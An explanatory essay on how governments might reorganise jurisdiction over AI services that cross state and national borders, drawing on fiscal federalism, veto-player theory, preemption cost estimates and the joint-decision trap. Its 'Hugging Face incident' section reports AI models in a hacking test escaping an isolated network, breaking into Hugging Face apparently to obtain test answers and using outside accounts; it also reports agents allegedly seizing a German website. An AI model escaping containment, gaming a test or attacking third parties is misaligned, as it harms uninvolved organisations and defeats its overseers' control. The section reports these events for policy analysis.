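# How jurisdictions reorganise when AI services cross their borders

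## Why AI services outrun the bodies that regulate them

ChatGPT is an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot from OpenAI, based in San Francisco, California. People use much the same product in every US state and every European Union country. States, countries and the European Union oversee it, but their borders predate the software and have nothing to do with it. Governments faced similar mismatches when aircraft crossed state lines and when cities outgrew their limits. They merged municipalities, handed powers to a higher level of government, copied one another's statutes or set up shared agencies, with mixed results.

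By late 2026, many jurisdictions had asserted authority over ChatGPT. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts and under that state's consumer protection law. They allege that the chatbot harms children and that the company misled adults about its safety. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users and says it will work with the states on industry-wide policies. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, and some also want to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states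 sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The effects of such a restriction could hardly be confined to one state, because OpenAI does not train a separate model for each state.

California can also legislate for OpenAI because the company is based there, and Congress can legislate for all fifty states. Cities have a smaller role. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited for bias before they use it, and this would apply to tools built on OpenAI's models.

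In Europe, the main body claiming authority over AI services is the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, such as assessing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors and to elections (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission shares supervision with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, because the service has its EU establishment in Ireland (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*). National data protection authorities also claim authority over AI services. The Italian authority banned ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, a decision that the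 lawyer Wery (2023) criticised as rushed and thinly reasoned in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*.

### The gap between territory and use

A jurisdiction is a territory in which a government may make and enforce rules. It can be a municipality, a state, a country or the EU. A system's reach is the set of places where people use it or where its effects fall. The mismatch is the gap between that reach and the territory of the body that regulates the system. Iowa's mismatch with ChatGPT is very large. The EU's is smaller because the Commission can act for all of the service's European users, but the EU still governs only part of ChatGPT's reach.

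The size of the gap also depends on which company a rule addresses. A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses it to serve people or make decisions about them. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. A bank that sorts loan applications with somebody else's model is only a deployer, and it mostly affects customers in places where it already answers to a local regulator. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, put duties on both developers and deployers. Most state laws of that year were narrower. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, count 107 of them in forty-one states, on matters such as sexual imagery and political advertising. The gap is widest for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them and by the developer's revenue. A handful of companies build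 these models, and the same model serves customers everywhere.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, found that firms working across borders often cannot tell whether or how the rules of states and cities apply to them.

States can make some progress by acting together under their existing powers. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every state. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, so the measures did not apply to the rest of the industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Meta quickly began urging its competitors to adopt similar ones.

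Even a regulator with a large enough territory may lack a rule that fits. The Digital Services Act has a category for search engines but none for chatbots. ChatGPT came under the Act's stricter duties because of its search function, for which OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. Redrawing jurisdictions does not solve this sort of problem, because it comes from the law's categories.

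### Who decides, who pays and who benefits

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why a mismatch between services and borders matters. *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (Olson, 1969) argues that the people who benefit from a public service should also be the ones who pay for it and decide on it. Each service then needs a government whose borders match the area of its benefits.

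A worthwhile service can fail because the government deciding on it is too small or too big, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that a team of inspectors who test AI models would cost $10 million a year and prevent $30 million of harm across the country, $6 million of it in one state. That state would have to spend $10 million to prevent $6 million of harm, so it does not hire the team, although the country would come out $20 million ahead. The other states would benefit too but have no reason to contribute. If instead all $30 million of the benefit fell in one state and fifty states split the cost equally, forty-nine of them would each pay $200,000 for nothing and have good reason to vote no.

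Olson had taxes and public services in mind. With regulation, much of the cost falls on the regulated company and, through its prices and products, on customers elsewhere. A state may therefore also regulate too much, because its own residents get the protection while outsiders share the cost. Fu and Phillips-Robins make this point about national markets, where a state has no good way to measure the costs its rule imposes on the other forty-nine states, and little reason to consider them.

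Switzerland has put the principle into its constitution. Article 43a of the 1999 constitution, approved by voters in 2004 and in force since 2008, requires the body that benefits from a public service to pay for it, and lets the body that pays decide what the service is like. It also confines the national government to tasks that the cantons, the Swiss states, cannot perform or that need uniform rules. People can still dispute which tasks need uniform rules and how direct a benefit must be before it counts.

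Taken literally, Olson's principle would produce a separate government for every public problem. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) describes two quite different ways of spreading authority, only one of which resembles this arrangement.

A general-purpose government handles many subjects, from schools to courts, within a fixed border that does not cross its neighbours'. These governments nest inside one another, so a resident of Des Moines lives in one city, one county, one state and one country. Single-purpose bodies do one job each, and their territories may overlap in any pattern that suits the job. A water district, for example, can take in half of one county and a third of the next. The United States had 12,340 such special districts in 1952 and 35,356 in 2002.

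Whenever one jurisdiction's policy spills over into another, the two have to coordinate. Hooghe and Marks adopt the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's rule that the effort of negotiating a solution grows exponentially with the number of parties until it becomes prohibitive. Even the number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 among eight states to 351 among the 27 EU members and 1,225 among the fifty US states. General-purpose governments limit the effort by being few, while single-purpose bodies limit it by taking on jobs that have little to do with one another. AI fits the second approach awkwardly, because a single model may be used in hiring, medicine and policing at the same time.

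An agency with a single task is still limited by existing borders. Italy's data protection authority deals only with personal data, but its powers end at the Italian border. Setting up a specialised AI agency inside one state therefore adds expertise but does not close the gap between where AI services operate and where the agency has power.

Olson's principle also leaves out people's attachment to their territory. Hooghe and Marks argue that comparing efficiency rarely settles a dispute over the borders of a general-purpose government, because people see the territory as a community and want it to govern itself. They call the creation or abolition of such governments "costly and unusual". Normally, tasks move between existing levels of government instead. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020) describe seventy years of such shifts, in which central states lost authority to both international institutions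 and regions.

### Five forms of reorganisation

Jurisdictions that want to close a mismatch have five broad options.

1. They can merge or redraw territories, as Denmark did in 2007 when it turned 271 municipalities into 98.
2. They can move the power up to a higher government, whose law may then displace theirs (lawyers call this preemption). Congress did so for air travel in 1958: after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that flew under separate rules, it created a federal aviation agency with exclusive control of the airspace.
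3. They can copy one law, each enacting the same text and keeping its own legislature and courts, as nearly every US state has done with the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other business dealings.
4. They can create a joint regulator or other shared agency by agreement, as New York and New Jersey did with the Port Authority that runs bridges, tunnels and airports on both sides of the Hudson.
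5. They can let one authority act for all, usually the one where the company has its base. Coimisiún na Meán, for instance, supervises TikTok and LinkedIn from Dublin on behalf of users across the EU.

Only merging jurisdictions or redrawing them changes borders, and the other options require states to give up less. A state that copies a law can repeal it the next year, and a state in a joint agency keeps a seat on the board. When a single authority acts for everyone, the other governments keep their borders and statutes but have to trust officials who are not their own. That is hard to do when those officials depend on a country that wants the company's jobs.

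Jurisdictions often combine these options. Europe supervises ChatGPT by moving power up to the Commission while keeping an Irish authority involved. When US states began drafting rival food-labelling laws in the late 1980s, Congress replaced them with national rules that the states could enforce but not alter.

### Three tests of success

A reorganisation can fail at three points, so judging one means checking whether governments adopted it, whether it stayed in force, and whether it delivered what its sponsors promised.

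Whether a proposal can be adopted is the easiest thing to check, and it rules out many proposals. Any proposal needs the agreement of certain people or bodies, called veto players, and even a well-designed one has no effect if it doesn't pass. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was partway through the legislature when Parliament's session ended and the bill lapsed.

Some kinds of public body last longer than others. Of the 1,063 international governmental organisations that existed in 1981, 723 were still there ten years later, according to figures that Hooghe and Marks cite, while about two-thirds of the US federal agencies of 1923 were still active after fifty years. These figures don't necessarily count against joint regulators, because some single-purpose bodies close when they have finished their job. Hooghe and Marks also observe that general-purpose governments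 tend to outlive the conditions that produced them, so a long life may reflect inertia more than merit.

It is hardest to establish whether a reform delivered what it promised. That requires a clear promise and some idea of what would have happened without the reform, usually gained by comparing places that reorganised with similar places that did not. For AI, there is almost nothing to measure yet. ChatGPT's extra duties in the EU do not begin until January 2027, and the October lawsuits have barely started.

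### What older reforms can and cannot show about AI

The main reason to look at municipalities, airlines and food labels is that evidence on AI is scarce. A second reason is that many of the same institutions are involved. Congress, which may one day override state AI laws, overrode state rules on car emissions in 1967, and it still works under the same constitution and is lobbied by the same fifty states. Fu and Phillips-Robins, whose whole argument rests on such precedents, also see an economic similarity. Building a large AI model costs a lot up front, serving one more customer costs little, and the models are fairly similar to one another. These conditions push towards a single national market like those for air travel or medicines.

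Municipal mergers are a weaker comparison for AI regulation, although they have some of the richest evidence. A municipality collects taxes and delivers services such as schooling and snow clearing, so researchers can judge a merger by its effect on the tax bill or the cost per pupil. An AI regulator does hardly any of this. It needs staff who understand the models, information that developers hold, and enough power to make a company on another continent comply.

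Size probably helps a jurisdiction more with expert work than with snow clearance. Large jurisdictions save money mainly on work with a high fixed cost, which they can spread over more people, and less on labour that has to grow with the population. Testing a frontier model is close to a pure fixed cost, because once one competent team has done it, every jurisdiction can use the result. The US Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, more than most states could recruit for the same work. So if municipal mergers saved little on schools, that would be poor evidence against pooling AI inspectors.

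To enforce its rules, a regulator needs some hold over the company. Municipalities can usually locate the people they govern, but a foreign AI company may have no local address. In July 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the American maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the authority found, among other faults, that the company had been late to appoint a representative in the EU.

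Companies can also move, unlike roads and schools. In May 2025 Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, removed the discussion site Reddit from its list of video-sharing platforms. According to *Irish media commission de-designates Reddit as a video-sharing platform service* (Munch, 2025), the listing had been correct, but the company that provides Reddit had since left Irish jurisdiction. Fifteen months later, when the European Commission designated Reddit under the Digital Services Act, it named the Irish regulator as its partner in supervision in its press release, but named the Dutch regulator on its supervision page, updated the same day. The trade publication PPC Land noticed the contradiction.

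The record of older reforms is most useful for predicting whether new ones will be adopted, since legislators guard their powers in much the same way whatever the subject. But it may still make AI reform look harder than it is, because people will fight to keep their town's name and town hall, and few are likely to feel that way about an office that audits AI services.

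## Working out which AI questions cross borders

A town can decide whether a company may build a data centre there, but it can do very little about how a company in another state tests a new model. People call both of these AI regulation, so a country that hands the whole subject to one level of government will probably suit some questions and not others. It is safer to take the questions one at a time and record five things about each:

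1. where the developer is
2. where the users are
3. where harm would fall
4. who holds the evidence of what happened
5. who can enforce a rule against the company responsible.

The location of the harm matters most, because Olson's principle would give the decision to a government whose territory covers the people affected. The smallest such government is a sensible first candidate, but it also needs evidence and a way to enforce its rules. If it lacks them, a government that has them must decide instead, or several governments must work together. The developer's home government can usually inspect the company. A government with only users in its territory can at least threaten to shut the company out of its market.

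| Question | Developer | Users | Harm | Evidence | Enforcement | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting a data centre | Anywhere | Everywhere | Neighbours and nearby electricity customers | The site and the power company | Town permits, state utility regulator | Municipality, with the state for electricity |
| Hiring tool | Often another state | Employers | Job applicants, mostly near the employer | Employer and developer | City and state agencies | State |
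| Companion chatbot for minors | One state or country | Children everywhere | Children at home | The company's chat records | State attorneys general, national regulators | Country |
| Testing a frontier model | A few cities | None yet | Anywhere online | The developer | Home government, and others where the company sells | Several countries together |

### Four questions at four levels

A data centre's customers may live anywhere, but its noise and building traffic stay close to the site, where the town can inspect the building and refuse a permit. The cost of electricity can spread further. A power company that builds new lines for a data centre may charge customers across the state for them, so the state's utility regulator should handle that part. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, an advocacy page, objects to the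 Trump administration's plan to seek a federal law that would override some state and local permitting rules for data centres. One argument for such a law is that a town has little reason to count the benefits to users elsewhere and may refuse too often. But a company refused by one town can usually build in another, so an override is only worth having if a great many towns refuse.

With a hiring tool, the employer and most of the applicants are close together even if the developer is far away. New York City accepts a bias audit only if it is no more than a year old, and Colorado's act, in its original form, requires "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, as Faveri and colleagues describe. A state has advantages over a city here because people commute across city limits and a state can more easily afford staff who understand the tools. The evidence on staffing is indirect, because it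 comes from governments' own use of AI. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares thirty such cases and describes local governments as short of oversight capacity, while reliance on private suppliers makes independent audits harder at every level.

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner in conversation. If a child in Iowa comes to harm, Iowa's attorney general can sue, as with ChatGPT, so the question could stay with the states if only the location of the harm mattered. But the company keeps the conversation records and normally runs one product for the whole country. If one state orders a change, the company must either make it for everyone or identify which users are children in that state. A national regulator can demand the records once and set one rule. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry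 into how AI chatbots affect children, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The FAIR in Education Act*.

A company usually starts testing a frontier model before the model has any customers. If the model escapes and does damage, the victims may be in another country and may never have dealt with the developer. Until 2026, this risk was mostly hypothetical.

### The Hugging Face incident

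In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack computer systems. It switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from trying and kept the test on an isolated network. The models got onto the internet anyway, then broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July and later added that the models had used accounts on four other online services.

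Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In an earlier incident in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) allegedly took control of a German website. The European Commission is investigating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

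The developer was in California, but the state had no reporting rule that applied. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the state's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running. An analysis for the California State Assembly puts catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In August a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation.

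A wider definition would help California more than any other jurisdiction. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on companies' internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. This restriction has good security reasons behind it, but it does not help a German regulator find out what hit a German website.

The European Commission can fine OpenAI, an American developer, because the company sells in Europe. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another American developer, whose model had attacked three organisations during tests. It asked, among other things, whether the attacks had hit anyone based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to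 3% of annual sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong inside a laboratory.

Outsiders know as much as they do because OpenAI chose to give some of them access. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what the agents had done, but only over 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident, according to Mission Local. In August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called for mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026). OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. For frontier testing, governments probably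 need to share information before anything else, because a country can hardly enforce its laws over an attack if it doesn't know where the attack came from.

### When one rule is better than several

When a question crosses borders, the governments involved still have to decide whether to have one rule or several. The standard way of thinking about this comes from the economist Wallace Oates, whose 1972 decentralisation theorem holds that local governments should decide on a service if a central government could not provide it more cheaply and its effects stay within each locality. Koethenbuerger (2007) points out in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* that this reasoning assumes the central government knows less about local wishes and so gives every place the same thing. Under those conditions, a uniform policy can at best equal what the local governments would have done.

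In an invented example, a safety audit of an AI model costs 10 and benefits each of three states by 6. A state that paid for the audit alone would lose 4 (6 − 10), so none of them does. Together, the three states would gain 8 (18 − 10). If they split the bill equally, each would pay about 3.3 for a benefit of 6.

In the second example there are no spillovers, but the three states want rules of different strictness, set at 2, 5 and 8 on a numerical scale. Suppose each state's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets, so large gaps count for much more than small ones. A single rule of 5 then gives a total loss of 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. Any other single rule gives a larger total (a rule of 6, for example, gives 16 + 1 + 4 = 21). If each state has its own rule, the total loss is zero.

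A single rule is better than several if the gain from acting together exceeds the loss from uniformity. Suppose a single law would gain three states $8 million through joint action but lose them $18 million through uniformity. They would do better with separate laws. If they instead wanted strictness levels of 4, 5 and 6, a single law set at 5 would cost them only 1 + 0 + 1 = $2 million in uniformity losses, leaving them $6 million ahead.

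The three states may not have to choose, because they could share the cost of one audit and still set their own rules on what to do about its findings. They would gain the 8 without losing anything to uniformity. This should often be possible with AI, because a test of a model produces the same facts for everyone, while people can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept in a hiring tool. This arrangement is less useful when the rule concerns the design of a product the company sells in one version everywhere.

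Larger spillovers can at first strengthen the case for local control. Koethenbuerger models two regions, one of which wants much more of a public service than the other. The region that wants more may spend so heavily that its neighbour benefits too, and a slightly larger spillover can then increase the advantage of local control over central control. This happens only where local control is already the better arrangement. Once spillovers are large enough to make central control better, increasing them further never reverses the result, so Oates's basic conclusion still holds.

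The assumption of uniformity is easier to challenge, since a national legislature can treat regions differently. Koethenbuerger cites later models, by Ben Lockwood and by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, in which it does. The problem is then political, because a bare majority of members may favour their own regions at the expense of the others. Requiring the legislature to treat all regions alike can even help, because it leaves less room for favouritism.

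Another option is a national minimum. *Tobin Meets Oates* compares several systems for providing a public service when people care about what others receive as well as what they get themselves. For a range of such preferences, the most efficient system is a national minimum that local governments can exceed at their own expense. Parents in Nebraska may well care about children in Florida, which would favour a national minimum for companion chatbots that lets states set stricter rules. The parallel is imperfect because a town that spends more on its schools pays for them itself, while a state with a stricter chatbot rule passes some of the cost to the company and its customers elsewhere.

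Oates also thought that separate rules let governments learn from one another's experiments. In *Environmental Federalism*, an article for the magazine *Resources*, he doubts that the United States would have adopted its successful 1990 trading scheme for sulphur emissions without earlier state and local schemes. That is a reason to let states try different rules for hiring tools while nobody knows which ones work, but a poor reason to experiment with frontier testing, where a failed experiment may harm people elsewhere.

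### What differing state laws cost

Oates's theorem sets aside any saving from having one rule instead of many. Technology companies say this saving would be very large. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. In November 2025, when Congress was again considering a block on state AI laws, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported this as the saving from a ten-year pause.

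CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, reached the figure by adding two amounts:

- **Cheaper contracts, $39 billion.** The federal government would spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. Wagener takes a CCIA finding that AI makes workers 15% more productive and assumes that preemption would raise the use of AI by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3%.
- **Extra tax, $561 billion.** Wagener takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $660 billion in the final year. He assumes that 17.3% of the extra output in each year goes to the federal government in tax.

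Wagener's tax calculation is seriously flawed because it credits preemption with all of Penn Wharton's 1.5%, as though state laws would otherwise wipe out every gain from AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that figure as a forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy, not of the difference between one federal rule and many state ones. Wagener's calculation for contracts credits preemption with only a fifth of the gain. Applying the same share to the tax gain would reduce it from $561 billion to about $112 billion, and the total to about $151 billion. Even the fifth is an assumption, and neither calculation rests on a measurement of how much state laws slow the use of AI.

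Wagener's estimates depend heavily on how he adds up the extra output. His earlier one, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), put the benefit at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracts and $204 billion in tax. The tax figure rested on a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which Wagener counted as a flat $120 billion of extra output each year. In November he used a lower growth forecast but let the gains accumulate, so that extra output rose from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035. The resulting tax gain was nearly three times as large, despite the lower forecast.

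The assumption of a fixed tax share is also doubtful. Faster growth raises less tax if more of the income goes to investors rather than workers, because the US taxes investment income and wages differently. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale model in which a slow boost from AI hardly changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth with a falling share of income for workers adds $216 billion.

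Opponents of preemption have mostly argued about the value of the state laws instead. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told S&P Global that preemption would be a heavy blow to laws that protect children online, workers and privacy. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents state lawmakers, objected that it would undermine the democratic process. These critics offer no rival figure, but they have found a real gap in CCIA's estimate, which counts the costs of state laws and none of their benefits. At least one critic, Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supports a single standard but argues that only Congress can enact one and that the president cannot override the states by decree.

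The number of state AI laws is a poor guide to how much they burden companies. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The Transparency Coalition, which favours regulation, counted more than 70 that year, according to CFO Dive. Neither count shows how many of the laws apply to a particular company, or whether it can obey them all at once.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025), which argues for a three-year pause, warns of "partial, duplicative, and conflicting rules". Duplication and conflict are different problems. In a case of duplication, two states might require a developer to report the same incident on different forms and by different dates. The developer can obey both laws with some extra work, most of which would disappear if the states agreed on one form.

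If one state is stricter than another, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. The Consumer Choice Center's *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers*, which also supports a pause, predicts that companies will do this by defaulting to California's rules. That prediction is hard to reconcile with CCIA's warning about fifty separate compliance programmes, because a company that follows California's rules everywhere does not need fifty versions of its product. The objection would then be that Californians are deciding for everyone else, which may be fair but is separate from the concern about compliance work.

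Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking another. Suppose one state required a chatbot company to alert parents when a child mentions suicide, and another forbade it to share a child's conversations without the child's consent. The company could run two versions if it knew where each child was, but it could not obey both laws if they applied to the same conversation. Wagener gives a similar example of a tool that employees in several states use together. He does not name two existing laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

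The distinction will matter more as AI takes over the paperwork. An article by LawAI cites law professor Paul Ohm, who expects AI to bring the cost of complying with regulation close to zero. The article itself is more cautious, because AI can compile documents and run routine tests but cannot shorten a compulsory waiting period, and it may not replace human testers where a rule requires them. Cheaper paperwork also would not help a company whose legal duties contradict each other. A list of such contradictions would therefore support the cost argument for a single national rule better than a count of state bills.

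## Finding out who can block a change

A single national rule normally needs the agreement of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and any of them may prefer the existing laws, however strong the case for change. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around such veto players. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), he compares political systems by whose agreement a change requires and how far apart those players' preferences are.

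### Where the acceptable ranges overlap

Tsebelis assumes that each player accepts a new rule only if they prefer it to the present one. A reform can therefore pass only if it falls within every player's acceptable range.

Suppose AI rules are scored by how strict they are, with higher scores for stricter rules, and the current rule scores 3. The House's ideal score is 4, the Senate's is 6 and the president's is 1. Each accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its ideal as the current rule is, so the House accepts anything from 3 to 5, the Senate anything from 3 to 9, and the president nothing above 3. Only 3 is acceptable to all three, so the rule stays as it is, even though the House and Senate both want a stricter one. If voters then elect a president whose ideal is 5, and who therefore accepts anything from 3 to 7, any rule from 3 to 5 can pass.

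The new president's veto makes no difference if the president's position lies between those of the House and the Senate, because the president will then accept every rule that both chambers accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". For someone planning a reform, the number of vetoes therefore matters less than the positions of the players at the extremes.

The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If the House could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would offer 4, its own favourite. The Senate would offer 5, the strictest rule the House would tolerate. Tsebelis points out that Congress has this advantage over an American president, who can only sign or veto the finished bill. In parliamentary countries, the government usually has it.

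A high voting threshold narrows the range further. Most major bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes, because a smaller majority cannot end a filibuster, in which opponents prolong the debate to prevent a vote. Suppose the senators line up from least to most strict and the 41st has an ideal of 3.5. That senator accepts only rules from 3 to 4, so nothing stricter than 4 can get 60 votes, which halves the room for reform.

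The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when the two parties shared control of the government as when one party held all of it. Tsebelis's explanation is that the filibuster meant a party in full control still needed some of its opponents' senators. The same reasoning applies to AI bills in 2027. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They will choose which bills come to a vote, but a major bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate. It will then need either the signature of President Trump, a Republican, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

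Real bills also deal with several issues at once. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. A legislator who dislikes losing the state laws might accept that in return for the audits, so combining issues can create an overlap where there was none. It can also give more people something to object to. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

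The players' preferences are hard to know in advance. Ganghof (2003), in a critical review of this research, distinguishes studies that assume these preferences from studies that try to measure them. If an analyst infers preferences from how the players voted, the theory will fit every result. A forecast has to rest on evidence from before the vote, such as earlier bills and public commitments, but many legislators have a short record on AI.

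### The joint-decision trap

In the EU's Council of Ministers and in the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, member governments vote on central decisions. Iowa's state government has no vote in Congress, where the state's senators represent its voters. Scharpf (1988) argues in *The Joint-Decision Trap* that when member governments vote on central decisions and must agree unanimously or nearly so, they tend to produce poor policies that are very hard to change.

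Governments defend their own powers, budgets and routines as well as their citizens' interests. Scharpf found that the German federal government often had to buy the agreement of the Länder, or states, by improving their finances. The federal government's share of total public revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983, with no matching fall in its responsibilities.

The other reason is what happens when the governments fail to agree. Before they set up a joint scheme, each can still act alone if talks fail, so none joins without expecting to gain. Once the scheme is running, the existing joint policy stays in force until they agree to replace it, even if circumstances have changed and most members want something new. A single member that still benefits from the policy can block the change. If the joint rules have replaced national ones, the other members cannot deal with the problem on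 their own either.

Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which encouraged surpluses by guaranteeing farmers prices far above world levels. Its subsidies rose from about 6 billion ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. West Germany was one of the two large net contributors, but it had insisted on high prices to protect its farmers. The members agreed on modest changes in 1984, when the money was running out and Britain might have left.

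Governments can do better when they look for the best joint result and settle separately how to share the burden. Scharpf calls this "problem solving" and contrasts it with "bargaining", in which each government defends its own share. Problem solving requires trust or a sense of common danger, and governments easily lose both. A serious AI incident might create that sense of danger for a while.

They can also relax the unanimity rule. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, brought majority voting into regular use in the Council. Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years. This suggests that much of the joint decision trap comes from the unanimity rule itself, although every member had to agree to give it up. Germany found its own rules harder to reform. *No exit from the joint decision trap?* (Scharpf,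 2005) describes how a high-level commission set up in 2003 failed to reach agreement. The country passed a constitutional reform only in 2006, under a new coalition.

States that founded a joint AI regulator could fall into the same trap. Each could decline to join at the start, but later changes to the regulator's rules might need every member's consent. A definition of frontier models based on computing power can go out of date within a year or two, and if changes needed unanimity, a single member satisfied with the old definition could block an update.

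### When most people would gain but vote no

A reform can fail even when a simple majority decides and most voters would benefit. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show this in *Resistance to Reform* with an example, restated here for 100 voters. A reform would give 60 of them $200 each and cost the other 40 $200 each, a net gain of $4,000. Forty of the winners work in an industry that will obviously benefit. The other 60 voters work in an industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will gain by leaving it, but nobody knows which twenty.

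Each of those 60 voters has a one-in-three chance of gaining $200 and a two-in-three chance of losing $200, an average loss of about $67. All 60 vote no and the reform fails, although 60 people in total would have gained from it. The voters are rational and have no special fear of risk.

Uncertainty can also help pass a proposal that hurts most voters. Suppose 10 voters are sure to gain $300 each. Among the other 90, 20 will gain $300 and 70 will lose $67, but again nobody knows who. Those 90 expect to gain about $15 each on average, so everyone votes yes. The 70 who lose can then repeal the reform at the next vote. Voters don't reconsider a rejected reform in the same way, because nobody learns who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that uncertainty favours existing rules on balance.

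*Resistance to Reform* developed the argument to explain a pattern in trade policy. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policies. These cases fit the argument but are weak evidence for it, since business owners may have changed their minds for other reasons. In a published comment on the paper, Ciccone disputes its general conclusion. He argues that people move into the activities a reform rewards, and may then vote to keep a reform they would have rejected if they had known the outcome from the start.

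A state considering a joint AI regulator is in much the same position as the workers in the shrinking industry. It knows which powers it would give up, but not whether the new agency would take up its complaints or spend its time on those of larger states. A trial period can reduce that uncertainty, and compensating states that lose out can make it matter less.

### Central and local control over mergers

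Municipal mergers in Europe let us compare the same type of reform under different veto players. *Problem indicators and territorial restructuring* (Askim, Gendźwiłł and Klausen, 2025) covers 39 European countries between 1990 and 2020. In 17 of them, the central government has the legal power to impose mergers and has used it. In the other 22, municipalities or regional governments decide, by law or long custom.

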